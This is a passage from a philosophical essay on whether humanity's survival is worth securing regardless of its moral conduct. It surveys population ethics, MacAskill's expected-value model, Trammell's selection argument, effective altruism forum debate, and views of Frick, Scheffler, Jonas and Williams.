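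The same reasoning also makes it hard to argue for survival. Suppose instead that adding Beom-seok at 1 raises Afryea from 5 to 6. A world with both of them at 5 would be better than this one, but the asymmetry implies that even that world is no better than Alone. So the world with 6 and 1 can't be better than Alone, although Afryea gains and nobody loses. Similarly, billions of decent lives might cancel out whatever else made survival good. People who hold the asymmetry can still say that survival is bad if too many future lives are wretched, but they'll struggle to say that any future, however happy, is better than extinction.

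The anti-natalist David Benatar applies a similar asymmetry within a single life. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone misses out on it. He infers that existing has real disadvantages compared with never existing, and no real advantages. Since every actual life contains some pain, he concludes that it would be better if there were no more people, "and indeed no more conscious life".

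Mogensen replies by comparing two short lives that a man called Csaba might have. In the first, he has a welfare of 1 in each of two periods and never suffers. In the second, he has 5 in the first period and -1 in the second. Benatar accepts that a life entirely free of pain is neither better nor worse than never existing. But the second life is surely better for Csaba than the first, because the extra happiness far outweighs the little pain, so it can't be worse than never existing, contrary to Benatar's view. Benatar could avoid this conclusion only by denying that anyone ever gains from accepting some pain now for greater happiness later, which would imply that training for a marathon is a mistake. His view also makes a worth condition almost irrelevant, because even if humanity became perfectly just and kind, a single headache would be enough to make a life not worth starting.

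### Excellence and decline

Perfectionists think that achievements in art, science, sport or politics are good in themselves, apart from how happy they make anyone. Nobody can achieve less than nothing, but a perfectionist who cares about average achievement might still not favour survival, because lesser achievements in the future would lower the average. Thomas Hurka, who developed the best-known modern version of perfectionism, thinks that averaging is much more plausible for excellence than for happiness. Mogensen suggests that Francis Ford Coppola's career might have been a greater achievement if he had retired to make wine after *The Godfather*, its sequel, *The Conversation* and *Apocalypse Now*, all made between 1972 and 1979.

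If we judge humanity as we would a film career, its survival would be bad when future generations fall well below the standard of the past, even if they live comfortably and treat each other well. Hurka also suggests that the first ascent of a mountain is the most valuable and later ascents are worth less and less. Unless there is always something new to achieve, a humanity that lasts long enough will eventually only repeat itself. Parfit drew the opposite conclusion because he thought the highest achievements matter most and were still to come.

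The comparison with a career isn't very convincing. A weak late film might embarrass Coppola, but a distant descendant who was bad at physics wouldn't make Newton look any worse. Perfectionists also usually define excellence as the full development of human nature. If people slowly evolved into contented creatures with no use for reason, they might develop their new nature perfectly, and this kind of perfectionist would struggle to explain what had gone wrong.

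### Handfield's two thresholds

According to all these theories, whether survival is worth securing depends on what future lives will be like. In *A good exit*, Handfield tries to avoid choosing between the theories by assuming only two principles, which he thinks any credible theory that values additional happy lives will include.

- *Better-with.* If everyone in a population is above some sufficiently high level of wellbeing, it is better that the population exists.
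- *Better-without.* If everyone in a population is below some sufficiently low level of wellbeing, it is better that the population doesn't exist.

Handfield thinks our strongest reasons to prolong the species are partial, meaning that they come from our own attachments and projects. People build schools, pursue research and campaign for justice partly in the hope that others will continue their work, and the last generation will lose this hope. He models each generation's wellbeing as the sum of private goods, such as its own pleasures, and shared goods, which it receives when later generations continue its work. If the last generation would have a wellbeing of 20 without children, and 30 if another generation took over its projects, it would have a good reason to have children. But if the next generation would have a wellbeing of -40, creating it would make the world worse.

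Handfield predicts that humanity will face this conflict if it lasts long enough. The Earth will become too hot for life long before the Sun swells into a red giant in about five billion years. Descendants who move to other stars will meet the same problem there, and eventually the universe will run out of usable energy. At some point everyone still to come would have a wretched life, and Better-without implies that it would be better if they never existed. Impartial reasons would then favour an early end, while the people alive would still want successors. He adds that admitting the time has come may take "great moral courage".

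Handfield's step from a hostile universe to wretched lives is doubtful. Dwindling energy could reduce the population without making people miserable. A colony with enough power for ten thousand people might shrink to a thousand and then a hundred, all warm and well fed, until the last few died of old age. Handfield's argument requires a period when people can still have children but can't give them a bearable life, and can be confident that things will never improve. He accepts that ten or twenty terrible generations wouldn't be enough, because better ones might follow, and for the same reason he doesn't think that climate change or nuclear war has brought us to this point. So even if he is right about the distant future, the reversal gives nobody alive now a reason to want humanity to end.

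Handfield's thresholds also depend on how well people live, not how morally they behave. A virtuous generation on a dying planet ought to be the last, while a cruel generation that lived comfortably could carry on as long as its victims weren't too badly off. Conduct matters only through the shared goods, whose value can be negative. If our descendants committed terrible injustices, their disgrace might make our lives go worse, and we could have a partial reason to prefer that they never existed even though their lives would be good for them. Handfield finds this less likely, since people with such hateful practices would hardly count as heirs to our culture.

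### Surviving times flourishing

The philosopher William MacAskill asks what we should do if the future is likely to be good but much worse than it could be. In *Supplement*, MacAskill (2026) treats the expected value of the future as the product of two numbers, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the probability that nothing happens this century to make the future almost worthless. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the value of the best future we could feasibly reach, with extinction set at zero.

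MacAskill's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the model with an 80 per cent chance of survival and a future only 10 per cent as good as it could be. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent of the best feasible future. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Leaving the risks alone and making the future perfect would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points. Improving the future from 10 to 12.5 per cent of the best feasible would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

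This argument is about priorities, and even those can't be decided from the numbers alone. MacAskill thinks that far fewer people work on improving the future than on protecting it, but that improving it is much harder, so he treats the two kinds of work as roughly equal in importance. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* starts from a gloomier forecast and argues that the worse we expect the future to be, the more effort we should move from preventing extinction to improving the lives of future beings.

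In the model, survival is better than extinction even if the future is mediocre, as long as Flourishing is above zero. MacAskill says explicitly that he assumes it is. Raising the chance of survival by ten percentage points raises the expected value by ten points multiplied by the value of Flourishing, which is a gain of 1 point if Flourishing is 10 per cent and a tenth of a point if it is 1 per cent. So his argument could support a priority condition, to the extent that humanity's conduct determines how good the future will be, but it doesn't support the claim that survival is good only if humanity behaves well.

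### When the future might be worse than nothing

Survival becomes bad in this model only if Flourishing is negative, and that can happen even when the future will probably be good. Suppose that humanity, if it survives, has a 70 per cent chance of a good future, worth +10, and a 30 per cent chance of a terrible one, worth -30. The good future contributes 7 to the expected value of survival and the terrible one subtracts 9, so the total is -2. If the chance of extinction is 20 per cent, removing it lowers the overall expected value from -1.6 to -2.

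If the good future is worth 10 and the terrible one -30, the good future would need a 75 per cent chance for survival to break even, because 0.75 × 10 equals 0.25 × 30. This threshold depends on how bad the terrible future is. If it were only as bad as the other is good, 50 per cent would be enough, and if it were ten times as bad, the good future would need a chance of about 91 per cent. Moral theories can change the break-even point as much as forecasts do. A prioritarian who counted the terrible future as -60 would need a chance of about 86 per cent. Negative utilitarians would give the good future no credit for its happiness, so for them survival could break even only if the terrible future had no chance of happening or if people also prevented a great deal of suffering that would have happened without them.

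With these numbers, improving the odds of a good future does far more good than changing the chance of survival. Raising the probability of the good future from 70 to 80 per cent would lift the expected value of survival from -2 to +2. A person who thinks survival has negative expected value today might therefore support almost any reform that makes the terrible future less likely, and would favour survival once reforms had made its expected value positive.

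Two branches, one wonderful and one terrible, are also a great simplification. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* objects to the idea that futures fall neatly into two kinds, because different groups may divide the future's resources among them. If one power used 70 per cent of the resources well and a second used the remaining 30 per cent cruelly, the total could again be -2, but this time with certainty. Good government in most places wouldn't be enough to make survival good if a minority could do harm on a large enough scale.

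### What would replace us

Counting extinction as zero leaves out anything good or bad that a world without humanity would contain. Animals would probably survive most disasters that killed every human being. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that some other species on Earth would eventually develop a civilisation, and he sees about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our region of space if no intelligent life from Earth did.

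In the example above, survival is better than extinction if its expected value of -2 is higher than the value of whatever would follow extinction. If nature or a new species would produce a future worth -6, humanity should survive even though its own future is expected to be worse than nothing. Survival would then be better as long as the good future had more than a 60 per cent chance. If the replacement were worth +2, that chance would have to be more than 80 per cent.

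People who expect humanity to be cruel often forget to ask whether its replacement would be kinder. Intelligent descendants of crows or rats would have evolved through the same competition for food and mates that shaped us, and they might also keep slaves and farm animals. We also have some reason to expect future people to share the values we would hold after careful thought, whereas we know nothing about the values of aliens. This should make pessimists somewhat less ready to welcome extinction. But given our ignorance, another species might also turn out to be much gentler than we are.

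Humanity's survival matters less than optimists may think if whatever replaced us would also be good. MacAskill supposes for simplicity that aliens would use resources as well as humanity would. If they were certain to take over everything we left behind, extinction would still be a disaster for the people it killed, but it would make little difference to the value of the distant future.

### Which world gets saved

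*Which World Gets Saved* (Trammell 2018) raises a different difficulty. Even if the future is good on average, the future of a world that we have to rescue may not be, because its need for rescue is evidence about what kind of world it is. Trammell's example is human psychology. Violence may keep declining until people live in permanent peace, or people may always go back to war and torture. An asteroid is equally likely to hit either kind of world, whereas a world war is much more likely to destroy the violent one.

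Suppose that a peaceful humanity would have a future worth +10 and a violent one -30, and that we are 80 per cent sure humanity is peaceful. The expected value of survival is +2, so deflecting an asteroid is a good idea. Now suppose that the chance of a war that kills everyone is 2 per cent if humanity is peaceful and 20 per cent if it is violent. If we stop such a war, the chance that we have saved a violent humanity is about 71 per cent, rather than 20 per cent, and the expected value of the future we have saved is about -19.

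MacAskill accepts the point and works out a milder version, in which every future is good. In his example, a well-run world has a Flourishing of 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, while a badly run one has a Flourishing of 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. If both are equally likely, the average Flourishing is 10 per cent. But if a catastrophe would have happened without our help, the world is almost certainly the badly run one, and the expected Flourishing is only 1.9 per cent. Preventing the catastrophe is still good, but only about a fifth as good as it first seemed.

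Trammell's argument is valid but difficult to apply. Nuclear war could start because of a faulty radar or a misunderstood order, and preventing such an accident is little evidence of how violent people are. One reader of the post objected that people's behaviour depends heavily on their situation, so a leader who nearly started a war might not be good evidence about humanity in general. The link can even be reversed, because a campaign that prevents wars by making people more peaceful mostly saves worlds that have become better. Trammell made this point about efforts to widen the range of beings that people care about, which lower the risk of extinction only if they first improve people.

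Trammell also suggested that someone who accepted the argument might oppose the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an organisation that tries to prevent the use of nuclear weapons. In practice, that would be a mistake even for someone who feared a violent humanity's future. Most nuclear wars would kill a great many people without ending humanity, and would probably leave the survivors more frightened and less kind.

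### Is the expected value positive?

Optimists often begin with what future people are likely to want. A powerful civilisation could share the values we would hold after careful reflection, care about things that seem pointless to us, or value exactly what we consider bad. The last is much less likely than the others, because there are countless things to care about and very few people want suffering for its own sake. Many more people would use their power to create happy beings than to create miserable ones. So a future shaped by deliberate choices should be better than nothing.

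This argument is weakest where people do harm without meaning to. People built factory farms to get cheap meat, not to hurt chickens, but they cared too little about the birds and bred them to grow so fast that many can hardly walk. If future civilisations use large numbers of conscious beings as tools, the harm from their indifference could outweigh all the good they do through kindness. A civilisation might also take wild animals along when it colonises space, which would spread the suffering in those animals' lives.

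How much such harm matters depends partly on how we compare the welfare of different species. A person has about 1,200 times as many brain cells as a mouse. If we weigh welfare by the number of brain cells, the suffering of wild animals may be small next to human happiness. But that suffering might easily outweigh human happiness if we use the square root of the number instead, which makes a mouse count for about 1/35 of a person. Nobody has a convincing argument for either choice.

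Optimists also argue that efforts to prevent extinction do other kinds of good. A programme that stops a pandemic from killing everyone also stops smaller pandemics, which might leave behind a poorer and harsher society. International agreements on dangerous weapons make it easier for countries to cooperate on other things. Future people could also relieve suffering that already exists and judge better than we can whether to expand into space. Optimists therefore conclude that reducing the risk of extinction is good on most theories that judge actions by their consequences, and roughly neutral for those who care almost only about suffering.

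That conclusion seems reasonable, but it is partly about the work rather than the future. Someone could believe that humanity's future has a negative expected value and still support pandemic prevention for its other effects. Critics of the optimists' estimate also don't need to show that the future will probably be bad. As in the example above, a 30 per cent chance of something terrible enough would make the future's expected value negative.

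In March 2025, members of an online forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, spent a week debating these questions. They voted on whether an extra person or grant would do more good by reducing the chance of extinction than by improving the futures in which "we" survive. The organisers defined "we" as intelligent life that originates on Earth, so if every human died but conscious machines lived on, that wouldn't count as extinction. At least one voter ignored this definition because it was so far from what most people mean. EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) lists more than a dozen essays written for the week, including one by MacAskill on moral error as an existential risk.

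Many who voted for preventing extinction agreed with MacAskill that improving the future might matter more, but didn't think anyone knew how to do it. In the comments in *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025), one voter asked for an example of a project from twenty years ago that had aimed at the distant future and still had a meaningful effect. Some voted for improving the future because few people work on it, which leaves more for an extra person to do. Several people objected that the choice was artificial, since work on safe artificial intelligence or democratic institutions could both prevent extinction and improve the future.

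A smaller group doubted that survival was good at all. Charlie Harrison warned that the future could be very bad if people treated digital minds as they now treat livestock. Another commenter, Dylan Richardson, thought this too pessimistic, because the most useful digital mind might be one that felt blissful about being useful. Tom Gardiner suggested taking the point of view of a battery hen, who might wish her distant ancestors had died out before people domesticated them.

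Some voters came very close to stating a worth condition. One wrote that avoiding extinction seemed bad if humanity never sorted itself out morally, and good otherwise. Matthew Dahlhausen listed four things that would make him think preventing extinction more important: an end to factory farming, serious steps to reduce the suffering of wild animals, meeting the United Nations' development goals no more than five years late, and a large fall in global inequality, to a Gini coefficient below about 0.25, which is lower than in almost any country today. The list is demanding, and it isn't obvious why a world that met three of the four conditions should be worth so much less effort to save.

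John Salter went further and wrote that the distant future seemed bad on average, so reducing extinction risk made things worse. Greg Colbourn asked why he didn't then try to increase the risk. Salter answered that this would be hard to do without breaking good rules, such as those against lying and killing. Another voter, Michael St. Jules, pointed out that a pessimist could instead try to persuade others to work on something else.

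## Reasons to preserve humanity that do not depend on its conduct

People who estimate the value of the future consider how well everyone in it will live. Several philosophers think humanity is also worth preserving for other reasons, much as we might save an old cathedral however many visitors will enjoy it. If they are right, humanity may be worth preserving even if it behaves badly, but some of their reasons apply only if it behaves tolerably well.

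### Humanity as something to cherish

If survival matters only because more happy people would live, it seems to make no difference when they live. Trillions of people living all at once before humanity died out would be as good as the same number spread over a million years. In *On the survival of humanity*, Johann Frick (2017) looks for a reason to want humanity to last, and doubts that adding happy people usually makes the world better.

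He proposes that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not for what it produces. Great works of art, natural wonders and cultures also have final value. The right response to such things is to cherish and protect them, not to multiply them. Someone who loves the Great Sphinx wants it to survive but needn't want a second one. The traits that make humanity special, on this account, include complex language, rational thought, art, science, a sense of history and sensitivity to moral reasons.

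Not everything valuable ought to last. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard pointed out to Frick that nobody has to want a good concert to go on for ever. Frick replies that we savour some things and cherish others, and that species and languages, which can last a long time if people look after them, are among the things we cherish.

Finneron-Burns objects that humanity is more like a forest than like the Sphinx, because human beings die and a forest lasts only if new trees keep growing. So anyone who wants to preserve humanity must want more people after all. This is true, but it doesn't seem to damage Frick's view much, because a forester can plant trees for the sake of the forest without believing that every extra tree makes the world better. The comparison leaves open how many people it takes to constitute humanity, and Frick doesn't try to say how strong the reason to preserve it is.

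In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a more general bias towards keeping what has value, even when something more valuable could replace it. Suppose a collector offers a village church a much finer altarpiece if the parish burns the one it has. Many parishioners would refuse. They value their altarpiece as a particular thing, not just for its beauty, and it may also matter to them because their grandparents prayed in front of it. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains the essay, the bias isn't absolute, so a large enough improvement could still justify the exchange.

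Cohen's bias would let people keep their own species even if they could replace it with a wiser one. Here it overlaps with the loyalty to one's own kind that Bernard Williams defended. A sceptic might reply that love is simply distorting our judgment. On this view, parents' unwillingness to trade their children for better-behaved ones may be a fortunate fact about parents rather than evidence about what is valuable.

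Anyone who answers the sceptic has to explain where the reason to preserve comes from. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, compares three explanations and prefers what he calls object-affecting conservatism, roughly the view that what matters is how things go for the valuable objects themselves. This works well enough for a painting that someone slashes, but it is harder to apply to humanity. To explain why a voluntary extinction would be bad, the view would have to count it as bad for humanity without being bad for any human being, and it isn't clear what that would mean.

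### What the living need from their successors

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live out their natural lives, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects many of them to lose heart. A scientist might see no point in looking for a cancer treatment that would take forty years to develop, and people might also care less about things with no obvious future benefit, such as writing history. In an essay for IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, John Danaher calls this idea the collective afterlife dependency thesis. The "afterlife" here is the continued existence of beings like us in an environment roughly like ours.

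The asteroid would also kill people whom readers love, so Scheffler turns to the infertility in *Children of Men*, where nobody dies early. He thinks the despair would be much the same. If so, people depend on the existence of strangers who haven't been born yet, and in some ways care more about it than about their own survival, since most people live cheerfully while knowing that they will die.

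This gives even quite selfish people a reason to prevent extinction, and it doesn't require future people to be admirable. But it may only give them a reason to want humanity to survive for a limited time. People know that the Earth will eventually become uninhabitable, and they still look for cancer treatments, so a few thousand years of successors might be enough to keep almost every present project worth doing.

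In later work, Scheffler adds that the value of humanity gives us reasons to extend the chain of generations even apart from our own attachments. He qualifies this by saying that the chain should continue "under conditions conducive to human flourishing" (quoted in Fanciullo, 2024, *Why prevent human extinction?*).

### A duty that there be people

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argues that modern technology has created a duty to ensure that humanity continues to exist, which earlier moralists never needed to state. He bases this duty on the idea of a being that can take responsibility, not on a duty to future individuals, since people who don't exist have no right to be born. As far as we know, only human beings can be answerable for what they do, so responsibility would disappear with them. Jonas concludes that keeping responsibility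 possible comes before every particular responsibility. He allows that an individual may sometimes have a right to commit suicide, but he denies that humanity could ever have one.

Jonas's conclusion is stronger than his premise seems to justify. A town needs firefighters, but it would have no need to keep recruiting them if it somehow had no more fires. Similarly, much of what people are now responsible for, including nuclear weapons and a warming climate, exists only because of people. Jonas needs the further claim that a world with responsible beings is better in itself than a world without them, which brings his view close to Frick's.

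*Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (Riedener, 2021) derives a similar duty from the theology of Thomas Aquinas. It covers only cases in which people cause their own extinction and leave no intelligent successors. Aquinas thought that God's plan for human beings shows in their natural inclinations, one of which is to have and raise children. On this view, individuals may stay celibate, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue. If humanity wiped itself out, it would fail in that duty for ever and lose the chance to achieve anything else God made it for.

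Riedener adds that such an extinction would be an enormous act of pride. Decisions about life and death belong to God, and people who died out because they couldn't control their own machines would have taken powers that weren't theirs. They would also have destroyed the only creatures on Earth made in God's image. Aquinas bases this likeness on the human intellect, so the likeness doesn't depend on how well people use their intellect.

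Christians may reply that God would prevent human extinction, or allow it only if it were for the best. Riedener points out that they don't reason this way about traffic accidents, since they still check their brakes. Christians disagree about procreation. Saint Paul seems to have thought universal celibacy would be best, and the medieval Cathars considered having children evil.

Riedener sees avoiding extinction as a duty not to do something, like the duty not to run people over, rather than as charity, so nobody can make up for neglecting it by giving more to the poor. But a duty never to risk extinction at all would forbid a great deal of useful research. He therefore relies on Aquinas's rule for harmful side effects, which allows an action only if the expected good is in proportion to the expected harm and there is no safer way to get it. This makes the duty more sensible, but it also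 brings back some of the weighing that a strict duty was supposed to exclude.

### Unfinished business

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett didn't think the happiness of possible people gave anyone a reason to create them, but in 1978 he still felt that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon". He treated this as a personal preference. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) tries to turn it into a reason that other people should accept.

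Knutzen thinks extinction would be bad partly because it would leave some projects that span many generations incomplete. Science, for example, aims at a systematic understanding of nature, and each generation can get closer to it. Knutzen thinks art has no such goal, so although it may be valuable to keep making art, nobody could finish it. Scheffler's account is mainly about keeping valuable things going, and a culture that never changed again could satisfy it. Knutzen thinks progress towards a worthwhile goal matters as well.

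This value doesn't come from making people happier. Knutzen compares a long future of cultural stagnation with a shorter one in which humanity achieves everything it can. People are equally well off on average in both, so the long future contains more total happiness, but the shorter one seems more meaningful. A critic could object that such achievements are as pointless as people holding up lamps to form a vast pattern that is beautiful from space but that nobody will ever see. Knutzen replies that the lights are pointless because nobody involved gets anything from them, while scientists care about understanding nature and can share in the achievement as members of a relay team do.

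He also excludes moral goals. Feeding everyone is more urgent than launching another space probe, but it isn't a reason for humanity to continue, because nobody would be hungry if nobody existed. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be such a reason.

In *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, Masny (2025) argues that this picture doesn't fit the usual understanding of a meaningful life. According to Susan Wolf, whose account Knutzen draws on, people's lives have meaning when they actively engage in worthwhile projects they care about. Such projects include painting and helping others as well as discovering things. If humanity's history gets its meaning in the same way, art and the effort to treat people decently must count too, and neither will ever be finished.

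Masny also argues that a humanity that had never started a worthwhile project would have a reason to survive, though Knutzen accepts that his own argument would give it none. A person who has wasted forty years has a good reason to begin something, and so would this humanity, which would have to stay alive to do it. Masny also does not see why a long history should be more meaningful in itself. If the same number of people completed science with the same effort in fifty years instead of five thousand, the achievement would be just as great.

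The example of the idle humanity is convincing. If an asteroid had killed everyone a hundred thousand years ago, it would be very strange to say that nothing of this kind was lost because no one had begun to do physics. But Masny's version gives up much of what made Knutzen's distinctive. It implies that extinction is bad because it prevents valuable things from happening, which is what a utilitarian would say about happiness. Masny claims only to have shown what would follow if history were meaningful in the way a life can be, not that history can have such meaning.

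### Debts to the dead

Finneron-Burns defends a contractualist view on which humanity would wrong nobody by freely choosing to have no more children. Kaczmarek and Beard disagree in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*. They think this choice would wrong people who are already dead, because many of them gave up their lives, health or livelihoods for future generations.

Their main example is a man called Jeff, who is dying through no fault of his own. A stranger, Michael, gives him part of his liver, which will shorten Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies within four months. Most people feel that Jeff has wronged Michael and not merely been foolish. In general, if someone makes a great sacrifice she wasn't obliged to make, so that others can achieve a greater good, they wrong her by failing to pursue it.

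Finneron-Burns replies that nobody can betray a trust they never agreed to. If a woman gives her neighbours a million dollars and hopes they will pay for their children's education, they do nothing wrong by spending it on a new kitchen. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, answer that the neighbours do betray her trust, though they may be justified in doing so. She trusted them to respond to the moral reasons her gift created, not to obey her wishes, and the neighbours' own needs can outweigh those reasons.

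She also objected that the argument assumes people benefit from being created, which her side doubts. Kaczmarek and Beard accept that they assume this but deny that it begs the question. They argue that we owe the duty to create happy people to the dead, whose sacrifices become more worthwhile if happy people follow, and not to the people we would create. They add that many of us are grateful to Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, Soviet officers who helped to prevent nuclear war, even though we would probably never have been born if they had acted differently.

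The duty is probably real but fairly weak. A soldier who died in 1916 may have been thinking of his own children, who have already lived their lives. Kaczmarek and Beard also accept that nobody has to make a greater sacrifice than the original benefactor did. Having and raising a child one doesn't want is far more demanding than drinking less, which is all Jeff had to do, and most people in history made no comparable sacrifice for the distant future.

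### Is the extra value worth having?

Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard all think that something besides the welfare of future people makes humanity's survival good, but they also care about that welfare. Fanciullo argues that these two concerns must sometimes conflict and that none of these philosophers can say what should happen when they do.

Suppose that there will be a thousand more people, and that each life is worth either +1 or -1. If 500 lives are good and 500 are bad, the total is zero, so any final value that humanity has in addition makes survival better than extinction. If one of the good lives becomes bad, the total falls to -2. If we should then prefer extinction, humanity's final value is less than the difference between one slightly good life and one slightly bad one. If we should still prefer survival, its final value must be larger. A value of 100, for example,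 would favor survival until there were 450 good lives and 550 bad ones. But it is hard to see what could justify 100 rather than 20 or 300.

Defenders could say that survival and extinction are only roughly comparable in this range, as the genius of Bach and Einstein may be. Neither man was the greater genius, but they weren't exactly equal either, because one more good paper wouldn't have made Einstein the greater. Fanciullo replies that survival must still become definitely worse than extinction at some point, and that nobody can say where. A view on which only the welfare of future lives counts avoids this problem, because it places that point at exactly zero welfare.

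This objection is weaker than it seems. A museum director whose building is on fire can't give an exact exchange rate between paintings and burns to the staff, but that doesn't make the paintings worthless. The welfare view also seems simple largely because the example puts every life on a single scale. Comparing a year of a chicken's misery with a year of a person's happiness raises the same problem. Fanciullo himself accepts that the extra value might exist and that we may just not know its exact size.

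### A humanity that will always be cruel

Suppose that humanity becomes secure and prosperous but also cruel, and that reform is practically impossible. People live long, happy lives, write wonderful music and make steady progress in physics. They also knowingly keep a hundred animals in torment for every person, and this will continue for a thousand generations. If the animals' misery counts for enough, the value of this future is far below zero.

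In setting out his welfare view, Fanciullo writes about the lives that make up humanity. If only those lives count, the cruel future is excellent on this view. If the animals' lives count too, extinction is better unless something even worse would follow it.

Kaczmarek and Beard's debt to the dead mostly disappears if humanity's future would do far more harm than good, because the debt exists only where a sacrifice makes a greater good possible. A woman who ruined her health campaigning for animals would hardly find her sacrifice more worthwhile if their torment went on for another thousand generations. A soldier who wanted only a comfortable life for his descendants would get what he hoped for, but Kaczmarek and Beard say that what matters here is moral reasons, not the wishes of the dead. Their account therefore sets a condition on humanity's moral worth, though most possible futures would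 meet it.

Scheffler's argument depends on whose attachments we consider. A vet who knew that later generations would use her discoveries to keep tortured animals alive for longer might wish she had never made them, because that future would make her work less meaningful rather than more. But people born into that cruel society would presumably be attached to its traditions and want successors to carry them on, so their reason to continue would be as strong as ours is now. Scheffler also appeals to the value of humanity itself, but this reason applies fully only where people can flourish. If flourishing requires decency, the reason depends on humanity's moral worth, but if it requires only comfort and culture, the reason could apply fully to a cruel humanity too.

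Frick also wants humanity to flourish, not just survive. Fanciullo quotes him as saying that when our descendants' lives wouldn't be worth living, the reason to ensure survival would be "outweighed or cancelled". If the reason is cancelled, humanity has to meet a condition before its survival matters at all, but if it is only outweighed, humanity keeps its value and something precious is lost even when extinction is better overall. The second reading would explain May's judgment that our extinction might be both a good thing and a tragedy.

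In this example, though, the human lives are well worth living, so Frick's exception doesn't apply. When he discusses the argument from happy lives, he sets aside the possibility that survival would greatly increase animal suffering. He admires humanity's sensitivity to moral reasons, which the cruel humanity has either lost or ignores, but it still has the language, art and science he also admires. He should probably say that there is still some reason to preserve this humanity, but that the suffering outweighs it.

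Cohen's bias toward existing value gives even weaker support. It can justify keeping what exists when a replacement would be somewhat better, but serious harm can outweigh it. The parish that refuses a finer altarpiece would still get rid of its own if the paint were poisoning the congregation. His view requires only that humanity have some value worth keeping, not that it behave well.

Knutzen can argue that physics is as unfinished in a cruel society as in a kind one. But he supports survival only insofar as things are developing in a good direction, and he thinks justice is something humanity must achieve *if* it continues. Someone who knows she could never feed a dog has a reason not to get one, because she would have to feed it if she did. By the same logic, a humanity that can't stop being cruel has a moral reason not to continue, and Knutzen admits that welfare might almost always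 outweigh the value of finishing science. On Masny's version, art would also give the cruel humanity a reason to survive that would never expire, but its failure to treat others decently would make its history less meaningful.

For Jonas, the answer depends on how the cruelty became permanent. If powerful institutions prevent reform but people can still recognise that they are doing wrong, they remain responsible, and his unconditional duty to preserve humanity still applies. But if earlier generations bred or drugged the capacity for guilt out of their descendants, those descendants couldn't be responsible for anything. They wouldn't qualify as the "genuine" human life that Jonas wanted to continue, since he cared about more than the survival of the species. He therefore requires humanity to be capable of morality, but not to behave morally.

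Riedener doesn't discuss futures of prolonged suffering, but his argument protects humanity most firmly. The cruel humanity has failed in much of what Aquinas thought God made people for, which weakens the appeal to their natural purpose. But it still has the intellect that makes people the image of God, and ending it would still mean taking a decision that belongs to God alone. In Genesis, God drowns nearly everyone for their wickedness. A Thomist can therefore believe that humanity deserves to end and still hold that human beings must not end it.

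## Who could pass judgement on humanity

In Genesis, God judges Sodom, and Abraham argues only about the terms. Anyone who thinks humanity must earn its survival, but doesn't believe in God, has to explain who sets the standard and who decides whether humanity has met it. In his 2002 lecture *The Human Prejudice*, the English philosopher Bernard Williams argued that there is no outside judge. He was mainly defending the habit of caring more about human beings than about other animals, but the lecture ends with an imagined tribunal that wants humanity removed.

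### No cosmic scale

Williams starts by discussing the old belief that human beings matter to the universe. Petrarch and his followers celebrated human dignity. Luther thought people were hideously fallen and couldn't save themselves, but he also thought their fall was one of God's central concerns. Bertrand Russell, who didn't believe in God, lamented how tiny and short-lived people were in a vast and pitiless cosmos. Williams thinks Russell was still ranking humanity on a scale of cosmic importance, but very near the bottom. He prefers the attitude of Frank Ramsey, who said the size of the universe impressed him less than it did some of his friends.

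If the universe has no point of view, it has no test for humanity to fail, and human activities can matter or fail to matter only from a point of view like ours. Luther could make sense of the opinion that humanity stands condemned because he believed in a God who could condemn it. Someone who says that humanity stands condemned before the universe then holds the same opinion without believing in anything that could pass that judgement.

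Williams applies the same idea to speciesism, the supposed prejudice of favouring a creature because of its species. Critics such as the philosopher Peter Singer compare it to racism and sexism. Singer thinks killing a person is especially serious because of capacities such as self-awareness and rationality, and that we should check whether each individual has them. Williams asks why those capacities should count when being human doesn't. If they count because we value them, he argues, then being human should count too, because we also value human beings. If they count because they make the world better, we are again imagining that the universe favours us, when it might as easily favour beetles. When people rescue strangers from a burning building because the strangers are human, they are acting on their own greater concern for humans and needn't believe that the universe shares it.

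Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, objects that Williams confuses where value comes from with how much of the world we consider when we judge. For Kahane, taking the cosmic standpoint just means considering everything impartially. An astronomer who believes that people invented mathematics can still use it to calculate the age of the universe. Similarly, someone who believes that all value comes from human attitudes can apply human values to the whole of history, and may judge humanity unfavourably. This seems right. Williams has ruled out a judge who stands outside every point of view, but people can still judge humanity on the largest scale by their own standards.

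### The ideal observer

Utilitarians often use an imaginary judge called the ideal observer, whom a philosopher in 1952 described as omniscient, disinterested and dispassionate, "but otherwise normal". In the simplest version, he wants as little suffering as possible. He is supposed to correct our bias towards those close to us, since most people worry more about a friend's broken leg than about a famine on another continent.

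Williams imagines an observer who takes on all the suffering in the world at once. The observer would feel the pain of every burned child and every mouse being torn apart by an owl as vividly as we feel our own. Williams calls this "an unendurable nightmare". He thinks that anyone who grasped this suffering even for a moment, and acted on it, would annihilate the planet and any other planet with as much suffering. Rather than recommend this, he concludes that we shouldn't model our concern on the observer's, and that we couldn't stay sane if we were able to care equally about everything.

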